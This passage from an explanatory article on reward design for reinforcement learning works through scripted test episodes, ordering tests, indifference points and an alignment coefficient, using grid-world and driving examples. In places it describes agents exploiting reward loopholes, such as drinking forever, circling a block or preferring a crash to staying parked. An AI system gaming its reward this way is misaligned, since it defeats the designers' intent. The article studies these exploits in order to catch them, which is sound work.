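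This may be a reasonable ranking of single moments, but the agent maximises a sum over many steps. To see the effect, consider two scripted episodes on the 4-by-4 grid. Both begin at the water just after a drink, with the food nine steps away, the longest distance on that grid. In one, the agent walks to the food, eats ten times, gets thirsty and walks back. Ten meals is a fair average, since the agent has a 10% chance of getting thirsty at each step. The return, without discounting, is

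$$9 \times 0.3 + 10 \times 1.0 + 9 \times (-1.0) = 3.7$$

In the other, the agent stays at the water and drinks for the same 28 steps:

$$28 \times 0.3 = 8.4$$

Under P25's reward, an agent that never eats therefore scores more than twice as much as one that does the task. Booth and colleagues confirm that the best policy under this reward is to keep drinking forever. The hand calculation overstates the score for going to the food, because it assumes that the agent never gets thirsty on the way. The agent has only a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of walking nine steps without getting thirsty.

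The same calculation suggests lowering b, the reward for being only hungry. The trip returns 9b + 1 and drinking returns 28b, so drinking returns more whenever b is above about 0.05. Even with b at 0, the trip is only 1 point ahead, and getting thirsty on the way could easily cancel that. P25 would also need a smaller penalty for walking back thirsty.

Another participant, P23, submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0]. Booth and colleagues found this reward valid in the easier layouts but not when food and water are furthest apart. The table compares both rewards using the same simplified calculation.

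| Reward | Steps to the food | Trip to the food and back | Drinking for the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| P25 | 9 | 3.7 | 8.4 |
| P23 | 9 | 14.05 | 14.0 |
| P23 | 3 | 11.35 | 8.0 |

When the food is three steps away, P23's reward clearly favours eating. At nine steps, the two episodes have nearly equal returns, and the risk of getting thirsty on the way makes drinking the better choice. When a hand calculation is this close, the designer should run both scripts in the simulator many times and compare the average returns.

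P23 had noticed this danger during the session, remarking that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would encourage the agent to collect points at the water, but still submitted a reward function that included one. Only 30% of participants mentioned how rewards add up over time, and Booth and colleagues say that overlooking this is the main cause of invalid rewards.

### Is it the reward or the learner?

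A trained agent may do badly because the reward favours the wrong behaviour, or because the learner has failed to find the behaviour the reward favours. The designer has to decide which to change, and a designer who guesses wrong may damage a good reward to make up for a weak algorithm.

The choice of learning algorithm can greatly change the results of training, even when the reward stays the same. *LocoMuJoCo* (2026) compares three algorithms on a simulated humanoid robot that had to imitate 13 recorded movements, such as walking and squatting. All 195 training runs used the same reward. PPO reached an average return of about 1,530, SAC about 1,260 and TD3 about 1,080. All three used the same settings file, so tuning each one separately might narrow the gap. But a designer who had tried only TD3 could easily have blamed the reward, even though PPO's return was about 40% higher.

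*Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2022) describes a simple way to tell the two problems apart, called the Optimization Verification test. In the book's example, a program learns to land a helicopter with its engine off, a manoeuvre that human pilots practise for emergencies. The reward might be −1,000 for a crash and a positive number for a safe landing, depending on how smooth it is. After training, the program's landings are rougher and look less safe than a human pilot's.

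The test computes the return of one landing by the human pilot and one by the program, using the same reward function:

$$G(\tau_{\text{human}}) > G(\tau_{\text{learned}}) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{work on the learner}$$

$$G(\tau_{\text{human}}) \le G(\tau_{\text{learned}}) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{work on the reward}$$

If the human landing has the higher return, the reward ranks the two landings correctly and the algorithm has failed to find the better one. Otherwise, the reward scores the worse landing at least as high, and a stronger algorithm would not help. The human landing only has to be better than the program's, not the best possible.

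In Hungry Thirsty, a scripted trip to the food can replace the human pilot. Suppose an agent trained on P25's reward never leaves the water. Under that reward, the trip has a return of 3.7 and the agent's behaviour has a return of 8.4, so the problem is in the reward. If an agent trained on [0, 0, 1, 1] wanders around without eating, the problem is in the learner, because the trip has a return of 10 and the agent's behaviour has a return of 0.

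Ng recommends repeating the test on many errors and counting the results. In speech recognition, for example, a program searches for the transcript with the highest score. If the scoring function causes 95% of the mistakes, even a perfect search would remove only about 5% of them. Someone designing a driving reward could run the test on 20 bad trips, each paired with a better scripted trip from the same starting state. If chance affects the outcome, each comparison should use average returns.

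Ng's lecture slides, *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, include a version of the test that covers a third possible cause, the simulator. If the program flies well in simulation but badly on the real helicopter, the simulator needs work. If it flies badly in simulation too, the designer then compares the human and the program.

When the test suggests that the problem is the learner, it shows only that the reward ranks that pair of trajectories correctly. Some third behaviour, which the weak learner has not yet found, may still earn more reward than the human's. A designer who improves the algorithm should therefore run the test again.

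The designer can also make this comparison before any training by scripting a mistake to use in place of the learned trajectory. The designer has to think of the mistake first, but mistakes like staying at the water or leaving the car parked are easy to think of.

### The cost of each attempt

Trial and error is also slow. In the Hungry Thirsty experiments, training one neural-network agent took 3 to 11 minutes. Testing 107 rewards with three such algorithms, ten times each, would take about 160 to 590 hours if the runs were done one after another, even though the grid is tiny and each reward consists of only four numbers. By comparison, a designer can work out the two returns for P25's reward on paper.

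Training in robot simulators takes longer. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) note in *FastTD3* that even leading algorithms had failed to solve many tasks in HumanoidBench, a set of tests for simulated humanoids, after 48 hours of training. Their algorithm, also called FastTD3, solves a range of these tasks in under three hours on a single graphics processor. Even at three hours per run, trying five versions of a reward three times each would take 45 hours.

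Faster training makes trial and error more practical but doesn't make the results easier to interpret. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023) points out that training is so sensitive to the algorithm's settings and the reward weights that it is hard to see what any single reward term contributes. Comparing returns on fixed episodes avoids this problem because only the reward function changes.

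Short trial runs can also mislead. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train longer after settling on a reward than while choosing it. Pan and colleagues' experiments showed that longer training can bring out reward hacking that was not visible earlier.

### A reward tuned for one robot learner

Seo and colleagues found an example of overfitting when they trained a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid to walk. With PPO, the existing reward produced a natural gait. With FastTD3, the same reward produced abrupt arm movements that would have made the policy unusable on a real robot. They suspected that earlier researchers had tuned the reward for PPO.

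A reward tuned for PPO worked with PPO but failed with FastTD3. With stronger penalties, FastTD3 learned a smooth gait, but PPO learned slowly with the new reward and produced a walk that was too slow to be useful.

The designer could use Ng's test to help explain the result, by comparing the returns of PPO's natural gait and FastTD3's jerky one under the original reward. If the jerky gait scored at least as high, the reward did not penalise jerky movement enough, and PPO had not exploited this. If the natural gait scored higher, the reward ranked these two gaits correctly and FastTD3 had failed to find the better one.

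Overfitting also makes it hard to compare algorithms fairly. If researchers tune a reward with their own algorithm and then test a rival on it, the rival is at a disadvantage. Booth and colleagues make the same point about experiments that remove one part of an algorithm to see whether it matters. A drop in performance may mean only that the researchers tuned the reward with that part in place.

### When trial and error is legitimate

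Knox and colleagues object on principle to changing a problem so that a particular solution does better on it. But they accept trial and error in two situations. One is when the designer is tuning a shaping reward that is kept separate from the true reward. Shaping exists to help a learner, so it makes sense to adjust it for the learner in use, as one would adjust a learning rate. Booth and colleagues also recommend this separation. With the two rewards separate, a designer who changes algorithms only has to retune the shaping.

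In the other situation, the designer learns something about the task by watching an agent. For example, a designer who sees a simulated car brake violently may realize that the reward has no term for comfort. Adding one corrects the task, and would be right whichever algorithm had trained the car.

Suppose the car never leaves its parking space, and the designer cuts the collision penalty until the car starts to drive. The designer has then changed the task to suit a learner that cannot yet drive safely, even though collisions are as bad as they were before. A better learner would later take risks that the original penalty ruled out. Starting with a smaller penalty and raising it to its true value during training, as described earlier, avoids this problem.

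Designers also catch some serious mistakes through trial and error. Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving rewards they reviewed, and suggest this may be because the designers had watched their agents and corrected any they saw. Yet seven of the nine rewards for which they could make the comparison still ranked crashing halfway through a trip above staying parked. Designers may never notice this flaw if their agent drives reasonably well in training, but they can find it by scoring two scripted trajectories, one that crashes halfway and one that stays parked.

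## Building a small set of test episodes

Comparing a crash with a parked car takes only two scripted episodes. A set of about ten can catch many more of the mistakes described so far, and running it takes almost no compute compared with a training run.

In one example, a simulated car has to drive a route of ten segments. At each step it either drives one segment or stays where it is. The episode ends when the car arrives, crashes or reaches a limit of 30 steps, and there is no discounting. The designer's draft reward gives +1 for every segment driven and −1 for a crash.

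### Choosing the episodes

The set needs a clear success, in which the car drives the ten segments and arrives, and a slower or different success, here a detour of 14 segments. The detour shows whether the reward function counts more than one way of doing the task as a success and still scores the better one higher.

In another episode, the car stays parked for all 30 steps. Doing nothing is nearly always an option for an agent, so if a harmful episode gets more reward than this one, the agent has a reason to cause harm.

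Some failures should come late in the task. A car that crashes after nine segments has already collected most of the reward for progress, so it is more likely than a car that crashes at the first corner to outrank the parked car. The example includes crashes after five and nine segments.

To find an episode of endless repetition, the designer considers how an agent could collect each positive term repeatedly. The draft rewards every segment, so the car can keep collecting reward by driving round the block. In the script, it drives five laps of a six-segment block, using all 30 steps and ending where it started.

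The designer then writes down how people would rank these episodes. The direct trip is best, followed by the detour and staying parked. Circling comes next, since it wastes fuel and takes up road space, and the two crashes are worst.

| Episode, from best to worst | Segments driven | Return under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Direct trip | 10 | 10 |
| Detour | 14 | 14 |
| Parked | 0 | 0 |
| Circling the block | 30 | 30 |
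| Crash after nine segments | 9 | 8 |
| Crash after five segments | 5 | 4 |

The designer has no view on which crash is worse but has ranked the other 14 pairs of episodes. The draft reward function orders eight of those pairs correctly. It ranks circling first and the parked car last, below both crashes.

Knox's lecture steps through a shorter version of this comparison, in which a car drives four segments and crashes for a return of 3, while a parked car gets 0. He calls looking for such mismatches the most powerful method he knows for finding misalignment in a reward function. For two episodes A and B, the ordering test is

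$$A \text{ is worse than } B \iff G(A) < G(B)$$

Both episodes in a pair should begin in the same state, as in Muslimani and colleagues' definition of a ranking. Knox and colleagues point out that a single failed pair proves the reward function has a flaw but doesn't show how serious it is. A strong human preference for the episode the function ranks lower suggests a serious flaw. A function that prefers a detour to the direct trip wastes some fuel, but one that prefers crashing to staying parked could get someone killed.

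### Why the verdict is an order

People find it easier to rank episodes than to score them. Few could say whether a trip that ends with a dented door deserves −20 or −35, but nearly everyone would rank it below the same trip without the dent. Tests that check exact scores also raise false alarms. For example, doubling every weight leaves the ranking unchanged, but a test that expects the direct trip to score exactly 10 will fail.

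Software testers use a similar method, called metamorphic testing, when nobody knows a program's exact right output. The tester changes the input and checks that the output changes in the expected direction. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to trained policies. For example, a spacecraft landing under stronger gravity should use more thrust. An equivalent rule for the driving reward is that adding a lap of the block to any episode must never raise its return. Gross and colleagues note that satisfying such rules is necessary for a program to be correct but doesn't prove that it is.

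Each verdict also limits which weights the designer can choose. Let x_A be the list of totals for episode A, such as segments driven and number of crashes, and let w be the list of weights. If A should rank above B, then

$$w \cdot (x_A - x_B) > 0$$

Let a be the reward per segment in the draft. Ranking the direct trip above the parked car requires 10a > 0, so a must be positive. Ranking the direct trip above circling requires 10a > 30a, so a must be negative. No weights satisfy both conditions, so tuning cannot repair the draft and the designer has to replace the term. The crashes are easier to fix, because a large enough penalty ranks them below the parked car.

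### Writing the episodes before tuning the weights

A designer who already has a favourite reward may pick episodes that it handles well, or see a surprising order and decide that it is acceptable. Participant P23 in the Hungry Thirsty study, for example, noticed a flaw in a reward but submitted it anyway. A written verdict makes such a problem harder to dismiss.

Tuning the weights to match a human ranking of the episodes, as Knox suggests, requires having that ranking first. With several weights and only a few episodes, many settings will reproduce the ranking, so it makes sense to set aside two or three episodes and run them only after choosing the final weights.

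### Running the scripts

The designer can calculate the returns on paper, as Knox and colleagues did for published driving rewards. They wrote out only the quantities that each reward depends on, such as speed, distance and the number of collisions, rather than every state and action. This is enough to find a mistake in the formula, but to find a mistake in the code, the designer has to run the scripts through the same `step` function that the agent will use in training.

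In a grid, a script can be a list of actions. In a realistic driving simulator, a fixed list of steering commands soon takes the car off the road, so a small controller works better. For example, it could follow the route and steer into a parked car after the fifth segment. For a robot arm, a designer might record a person operating it by remote control. Placing the objects in their final positions by hand is quicker, but it tests only the reward for that final state, not the rewards the arm would have received on the way.

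If traffic or sensor noise is random, each script needs a fixed seed, the number from which the simulator generates its random events. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni and colleagues, 2025) defines a test case for a policy as a starting state and a seed, and the same definition works here. In Gymnasium, the designer passes the seed to `reset`. Two scripts with the same seed may still produce different traffic once their actions diverge, because the simulator may use its random numbers in a different order. When two returns are close, the designer should compare averages over many seeds.

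The log should record each reward term separately, as well as the total. According to Farama's Gymnasium documentation, the extra information that `step` returns may include the individual terms. The log should also record `terminated` (a true ending) and `truncated` (a cut-off) separately. Older versions combined them in a single `done` value, as Farama's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* explains. In the driving example, each crash should set `terminated`, and the parked car should set only `truncated` if the 30-step limit exists just to keep training short.

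Any known quirk of the simulator deserves its own episode. Suppose the route planner calculates a new route whenever the car leaves the old one, and the designer's new reward gives a point for each segment by which the remaining route gets shorter. The code compares the remaining route with its value one step earlier, but it discards the earlier value whenever the planner reroutes. On each lap of the block, three segments bring the car closer and earn 3 points. The other three take it further away and should lose 3 points, but the code never subtracts them. The five laps should return 0 under the formula, but the simulator returns 15, which is more than the direct trip. An exact expected number is useful here because it tests whether the code matches the formula.

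### Repairing the draft

The draft's main problem is that it measures distance driven. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found this flaw in many driving rewards, which increase with distance or speed even when the car is heading away from its goal. They recommend measuring the distance to the goal along the route rather than in a straight line, because roads rarely run straight.

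In the revised reward, the car earns 1 point for each segment it cuts from the remaining route and loses 1 for each segment it adds. The crash penalty rises from 1 to 50. The designer then runs the whole set of test episodes again.

| Episode, from best to worst | Draft | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Direct trip | 10 | 10 |
| Detour | 14 | 10 |
| Parked | 0 | 0 |
| Circling the block | 30 | 0 |
| Crash after nine segments | 8 | −41 |
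| Crash after five segments | 4 | −45 |

Twelve of the 14 pairs are now in the right order, and the other two are tied. The ties are between the direct trip and the detour, and between parking and circling. Both successful trips rank above everything else, and both crashes rank below the parked car.

Two episodes that tie without discounting can be ranked wrongly during training. If the learning algorithm uses a discount factor of 0.99 and each lap begins with the three segments towards the goal, the points gained by approaching count slightly more than the points lost later by driving away. The five laps then return about 0.39, so the agent scores higher by circling than by staying parked. Calculating every return with the algorithm's discount factor as well can reveal such errors.

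A time penalty would separate the direct trip from the detour, but not parking from circling, which both last 30 steps. Circling is worse because it uses fuel. Suppose the designer subtracts 0.1 per segment driven for fuel and wear, and another 0.1 per step because passengers want to arrive soon. The log now contains these totals.

| Episode | Progress | Fuel | Time | Crash | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
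| Direct trip | 10 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 8 |
| Detour | 10 | −1.4 | −1.4 | 0 | 7.2 |
| Parked | 0 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Circling the block | 0 | −3 | −3 | 0 | −6 |
| Crash after nine segments | 9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −50 | −42.8 |
| Crash after five segments | 5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −50 | −46 |

All 14 pairs are now in the right order, but this doesn't determine the size of the crash penalty. With the weights in the table, a penalty of 15 or 1,000 would also pass, because each ranks the crashes below everything else. Choosing between them requires knowing how much risk people accept, which is measured with indifference points in the next section.

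### The hardest layout

The designer should repeat the test episodes in the hardest layouts the simulator can produce. In Hungry Thirsty, many rewards that worked when food and water were close together failed when the two were far apart. For the driving reward, the hard case is a long route, because the points for progress grow with distance while the crash penalty stays at 50. On a route of 100 segments, with a time limit to match, a car that crashes after 90 segments gets 90 points for progress and loses 50 for the crash and 18 for fuel and time. Its return is 22, far above a parked car's.

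Changing the time limit can also change which behavior scores best. Suppose someone raises it from 30 steps to 1,000 on the original route, and a fallen tree blocks the road after five segments. Waiting there until the limit returns 5 − 0.5 − 100 = −95.5, while driving into the tree returns −46. The agent now does better by crashing, even though the reward function is the same. Abouelazm and colleagues describe the same danger for progress rewards in general, since the total penalty for a long wait can exceed the penalty for a collision.

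One way to pick layouts is to adapt the method Betten and colleagues use to choose test cases for policies. They run several trained policies on each candidate case and keep only those that at least one policy passes. They prefer cases that most of the other policies fail, and they keep only the hardest case of each kind so that the set stays varied. Solvability also matters when testing rewards, because if no car could reach the goal, staying parked may be the right choice, and a reward that ranks it first is not at fault.

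### Pairs that differ in one bad act

When two episodes differ in many ways and their returns rank them in the wrong order, the ranking doesn't show which reward term caused the error. A minimal pair is two episodes that are identical except for one bad action, so the difference between their returns is the penalty for that action.

Suppose the direct trip includes a traffic light that stays red for three steps. The car waits in one script and drives through the red light in the other.

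| Reward | Waits at the red light | Drives through |
|---|---|---|
| Progress and crash penalty only | 10 | 10 |
| With fuel and time added | 7.7 | 8 |
| With a penalty of 5 for running a red light | 7.7 | 3 |

The tie in the first row shows that the reward has no term for red lights. Adding the time penalty fixed another problem but broke this tie, so that running a red light scored 0.3 higher than obeying it. Designers need to rerun the whole set after every change, including the pairs that passed before.

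A pair like this can also come from a trained agent. Knox and colleagues suggest taking an episode in which the agent does something undesirable and changing it as little as possible to remove the bad act. If the original has the higher return, the reward probably contains a loophole. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, compare only episodes that differ in at most two quantities, because they expect such pairs to be easier to judge. *PROF* (2025) creates worse episodes automatically by adding noise to expert ones, and scores a reward partly by how often the expert episodes get the higher return. Adding noise saves the designer work but is unlikely to produce a deliberate exploit such as circling the block.

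### What the ordering test found in driving research

Knox and colleagues used this kind of testing in their review of 19 driving papers, including all those they found at leading robotics and machine learning venues. They studied ten closely and wrote to the authors for missing details. They applied eight checks. Failing any of the first four identifies a problem with the reward, while failing any of the last four is only a warning.

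| Check | Sign of trouble | Result in the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a method, with no argument that this is safe | 13 of 19 clearly used shaping, and none of the 8 examined closely discussed its safety |
| Ordering | A worse episode has the higher return | 7 of 9 failed |
| Risk tolerance | The reward accepts more risk than people do | The other 2 of the 9 failed |
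| Learnable loophole | A trained agent has a bad habit that the reward pays for | One clear example, a racing car that kept to the centre of the track |
| Missing outcome | The reward ignores something people care about | Not counted |
| Redundant outcome | Two terms measure the same thing | Not counted |
| Trial and error | The designer tuned the reward by watching agents train | All 8 whose authors described their process |
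| Incomplete description | The paper omits the reward, discount factor, endings or step length | 9 of 10 |

Knox and colleagues excluded one of the ten closely studied papers from the ordering test because collisions appear to be impossible in its task. For the other nine, they estimated the undiscounted returns of a crash halfway through the trip, a parked car and a successful trip.

| Driving task | Crash halfway | Parked | Success |
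|---|---|---|---|
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| CARLA, the original paper | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| CARLA, with imitation learning | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| CARLA, with a motion planner | 174.8 | −3,711 | 549.6 |
| CARLA, end-to-end driving | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Highway | 673.9 | 0 | 1,358 |
| Racing video game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |

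Only the rewards for the crowd and the intersection rank the parked car above the crash. (For the crowd, the paper prints a crash return of −515.71, but its penalty formula gives −2,342, which matches its later calculations.) Both subtract points for time and give none for driving. The seven that fail all depend on speed or progress at every step, and over hundreds of steps those points outweigh the collision penalty. In the roundabout task, the car regains the 10 points lost in a collision in about a fifth of a second. In the end-to-end task, it makes up the collision penalty in a tenth of a second.

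In their estimates, Knox and colleagues mostly used a route length of one kilometre where a paper gave none, and they assumed that the car drove very well until the crash. This raises the crash's return, but even a tenth of the estimate would leave the crash ahead in all seven cases. The result for the original CARLA paper is less certain because it depends on the unit of damage. The racing game is also a special case because video games aren't expected to meet road safety standards. Five of the seven rewards still fail this short arithmetic test if those two are excluded.

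### Would a heavy penalty stop the car from moving?

One objection is that large crash penalties make learning harder. Suppose an untrained agent crashes halfway on every second trip. Under the revised reward without fuel and time, it averages

$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times (-45) = -17.5$$

Staying parked returns 0, so the agent may learn never to move and so never improve. With the draft's penalty of 1, the same agent averages a return of 7 and keeps driving. On this view, a small penalty lets the agent gather the experience it needs.

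Knox and colleagues accept that an agent could get stuck in this way, but they don't think the task should be changed to fix it. They instead recommend the two remedies described earlier, a better starting policy and a penalty that rises to its true value during training. They also point out that how lenient the penalty must be depends on how well the agent currently drives, so no fixed lenient value will suit all of training.

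With a penalty of 5, a crash halfway through a trip returns 0, and the beginner averages 5 and keeps driving. Once the agent has improved and crashes on only one trip in ten, it averages 9. Eliminating the remaining crashes would then gain it only 1 point, compared with 5.5 under a penalty of 50, so the smaller penalty gives the improved agent little incentive to become safe.

Knox and colleagues did not test their alternatives in an experiment, and they leave showing that agents can learn from a reward that passes the checks to future work. So the ordering test can show that a lenient reward describes the wrong task, but not that an agent will learn easily from a corrected one.

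### Looking for episodes automatically

A small handwritten set contains only mistakes somebody has thought of. In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues found no comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards apart from these eight manual checks. They considered it impractical to verify by hand that a reward never encourages undesired behaviour in a domain as complex as driving, and suggested starting from existing tools that automatically generate dangerous traffic situations.

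Another approach is formal verification, in which a program searches a mathematical model of the task for violations of a rule. An earlier project, *MOVEMO*, used it on a reward for a simulated racing car and found bugs before the agent received the reward. In *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, Gu (2024) responds to the call for an automatic framework and describes the reward as a small state machine. In normal driving, the points for safety, progress and comfort all rise. When the car gets too close to an obstacle, the safety points fall and the others stop rising. The designer can then use a tool called UPPAAL to check, for example, that the weighted total is never positive while the car is in danger.

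If the rule fails, the tool can return a counterexample, a sequence of events that breaks the rule. This is in effect a new test episode that nobody had to think of. However, the search covers a simplified model of the car and traffic, so it can miss bugs in the simulator itself. In Gu's earlier work, a related exhaustive search for a strategy that never crashes took time that grew exponentially with the length of the episode.

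Other recent systems keep the ordering test and automate the steps around it. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (2024) checks that successful episodes have higher returns than unsuccessful ones whenever a language model rewrites the reward, which avoids retraining an agent each time. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues design a reward without running the simulator. Their program makes up episodes as lists of totals, such as the number of critical cases in a pandemic and the severity of the lockdown. It picks the pairs whose ranking varies most across the possible weights and requests a verdict on each. It then uses 1,000 to 2,000 verdicts to calculate the weights.

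When a language model gave the verdicts based on a realistic written description of the goals, this method usually matched the intended ranking better than a reward function written directly by a model. In one insulin task, agreement was 0.85 for this method and 0.27 for the directly written reward, where 1 is perfect. The method did worse on one traffic task. No people judged the made-up episodes in these experiments, so it is unclear whether people could judge them sensibly, especially when an episode is physically impossible.

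One verdict is enough to reject a reward that clearly contradicts it, for example by scoring a crash above a parked car. Predicting which of several plausible rewards will train the best agent takes many more verdicts. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) tested this in a racing game with 400 verdicts from a model that interprets images. A reward's agreement with those verdicts predicted which trained agents the model would favour, but it took about 100 verdicts for the predictions to be comfortably better than guessing.

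## Measuring risk tolerance and agreement with human judgement

The final driving reward in the ten-segment example passed every ordering test, but versions with much smaller or larger crash penalties would pass too. To tell them apart, the designer has to compare a safe episode with a gamble.

### Indifference points

A car that sets off may arrive or crash, while a car that stays parked is safe. The indifference point is the probability of success, p, at which the reward function values the gamble and the safe alternative equally:

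$$G(\text{safe}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{failure})$$

Solving for p gives

$$p = \frac{G(\text{safe}) - G(\text{failure})}{G(\text{success}) - G(\text{failure})}$$

Before the designer added fuel and time costs, a successful trip returned 10, staying parked 0 and a crash halfway −45. The indifference point, where driving and staying parked have the same expected return, is therefore a success rate of 45/55, or about 0.82. Above this rate, driving scores higher on average, even if the agent crashes on nearly one trip in 5.5.

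With fuel and time included, a successful trip returns 8 and staying parked returns −3. The table shows how much risk is worth taking under each penalty, given these returns.

| Crash penalty | Return of a crash halfway | Crash rate at which driving and parking tie |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −11 | 58% of trips |
| 50 | −46 | 20% |
| 1,000 | −996 | 1.1% |

The method works outside driving too. Knox and colleagues recommend choosing a safe alternative that the agent can achieve with certainty, often by doing nothing, and comparing it with the good and bad outcomes of taking a risk. In one of their examples, a video game player can finish the level at once or look for more points first and risk running out of time. If finishing at once returns 100, finishing with extra points 120 and running out of time 0, searching has the higher expected return when its chance of success is above 83%. The designer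 then asks whether people would take the gamble at those odds.

The calculation assumes that the safe alternative ranks between failure and success, so the ordering test comes before it. Under the original CARLA reward, a crash halfway returns an estimated 501 and staying parked returns 0, so driving scores higher even when every trip ends in a crash.

### Comparing a reward with human drivers

Accident statistics usually count crashes by distance, so Knox and colleagues convert the indifference point into kilometres per crash:

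$$\text{km per crash} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p} + 0.5\right) \times d$$

Here d is the length of a successful trip in kilometres, the fraction is the number of successful trips per crash, and the 0.5 is the half trip before the crash. If the ten segments cover one kilometre, the simple reward with a penalty of 50 gives (4.5 + 0.5) × 1 = 5 km per crash. The weights give the same figure, because each 100 metres earns 1 point and a crash loses 50 points, so it takes 5 km of driving to offset one crash.

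Knox and colleagues compared nine published driving rewards with estimates based on police-reported crashes in the United States. Seven of the nine ranked crashing above staying parked, so they set no limit on crashes. The returns listed earlier imply that the reward for driving through a crowd allows one crash in 26 trips, and the reward for crossing an intersection allows one in six.

The least safe human drivers in the comparison were drunk 16- and 17-year-olds. Knox and colleagues estimated their crash rate by multiplying the usual rate for that age group by 37. A car that crashed 2,000 times as often as these teenagers would be acceptable under even the strictest of the nine rewards.

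They chose this benchmark because US law allows 16- and 17-year-olds to drive but forbids drunk driving, which puts rough limits on the risk that society accepts. The comparison is imprecise, since a simulator may count minor bumps that drivers never report to the police, but this difference is unlikely to explain a factor of 2,000.

### Setting a penalty from acceptable risk

The designer can also start with the risk that people accept and work out the penalty. Let q be the highest acceptable probability of a crash on one trip and C the crash penalty. In the simple driving reward, a crash halfway returns 5 − C, so the penalty has to satisfy

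$$10(1-q) + q(5-C) = 0$$

which gives

$$C = 5 + \frac{10(1-q)}{q}$$

For one crash in 100,000 trips, C = 5 + 10 × 99,999 = 999,995, or about a million. On a one-kilometre route, that crash rate is about 100,000 km per crash.

This calculation gives the crash rate at which driving stops being worthwhile, not the rate the trained agent will have. An agent that can drive more safely still earns more reward by doing so.

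The crash penalty also determines smaller choices within a trip. If the agent loses 0.1 points for each step of delay and a million for a crash, it gains by waiting one step whenever this reduces the chance of a crash by more than one in ten million. People may find such a car too cautious. The designer can check this with a minimal pair in which the car crosses an empty junction either immediately or after waiting 20 steps. If the reward favours waiting because of a risk that people would ignore, the weights for time and progress are too small relative to the crash penalty.

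### Learning and clipping with a penalty of a million

A policy that crashes halfway through every second trip early in training averages a reward of about −500,000, so it quickly learns to stay parked. Starting with a better policy or raising the penalty during training can help, as described earlier.

A very safe agent poses a different problem, because its average return is hard to estimate. If it crashes once in 100,000 trips, nearly every trip earns 10 points, but a crash loses a million. Its average return is close to 0 with a standard deviation of about 3,200 points, so estimating the average to within about 1 point takes roughly ten million trips. With fewer trips, the learning algorithm gets little information about whether a small change has made the agent safer.

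Clipping every reward to between −1 and 1, as some algorithms do, is more dangerous because it changes the ranking. Each segment still earns 1 point, but a crash loses only 1, as in the designer's first draft. The agent therefore learns from a reward under which one crash every 100 metres is acceptable.

Clipping or rescaling rewards after the reward function returns them doesn't change the function's code, so an ordering test that calls only that function will still pass. The designer should calculate the returns of the handcrafted episodes from the rewards that reach the learning algorithm.

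Dividing every reward by a million avoids clipping and preserves the ranking, but a segment then earns only 0.000001 points, which may be too small a signal for a neural network to learn from. Raising the penalty gradually doesn't avoid clipping, because any penalty above 1 has the same effect as a penalty of 1.

### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

A designer with several imperfect drafts may want a single score for how well each one matches human judgement. Muslimani and colleagues define such a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), which they adapted from Kendall's tau. A workshop paper, *Analyzing Reward Functions via Trajectory Alignment*, had already used it to measure misalignment in rewards written by people. The formula is

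$$\text{TAC} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

P is the number of pairs that are in the same order in the reward's ranking and the person's, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's. A score of 1 means complete agreement and −1 means complete disagreement.

Suppose a person ranks ten pairs without ties. The reward gets eight right and one wrong, and ties the other. Then

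$$\text{TAC} = \frac{8-1}{\sqrt{(8+1+1)(8+1+0)}} = \frac{7}{\sqrt{90}} \approx 0.74$$

When there are no ties, the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + TAC)/2, so a TAC of 0.6 corresponds to 80%.

TAC doesn't require a judgement on every pair. In the ten-segment example, the designer can leave out the comparison between the two crashes and score the other 14 pairs.

| Driving reward | Right | Wrong | Tied | TAC |
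|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Progress towards the goal, crash penalty of 50 | 12 | 0 | 2 | 0.93 |
| With fuel and time added | 14 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The perfect score in the last row would be the same with a penalty of 15 or 1,000. To make TAC sensitive to risk, the designer can add gambles to the set and use their expected returns. For example, with a penalty of 50, a driver who completes 99 of 100 trips and crashes halfway through the other has an expected return of 0.99 × 8 + 0.01 × (−46) = 7.46.

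Suppose people rank this driver below a car that circles the block but above a guaranteed crash. Including the driver adds six pairs, and the reward misorders three of them by ranking the driver above the detour, the parked car and the circling car. TAC drops from 1 to (17 − 3)/20 = 0.70. With a penalty of 1,000, only two pairs are wrong and TAC is 0.80. With a penalty of a million, TAC returns to 1.

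TAC gives every pair the same weight. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a reward function ranks a driver who crashes on every tenth trip above a parked car but orders the other five pairs correctly, for a TAC of 0.67. A reward function with one harmless error, such as ranking a detour above the direct trip, could have the same score, so the designer still needs to look at the pairs that were ranked incorrectly.

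### When changing the reward leaves TAC the same

Some changes to a reward have no effect on how it ranks behaviour, so they shouldn't affect its TAC. Muslimani and colleagues prove that TAC stays the same if the designer multiplies every reward by the same positive number, adds a constant to every reward or adds potential-based shaping. Their proofs assume that episodes never end. The proof for shaping also assumes that the two episodes in each pair have the same distribution of starting states.

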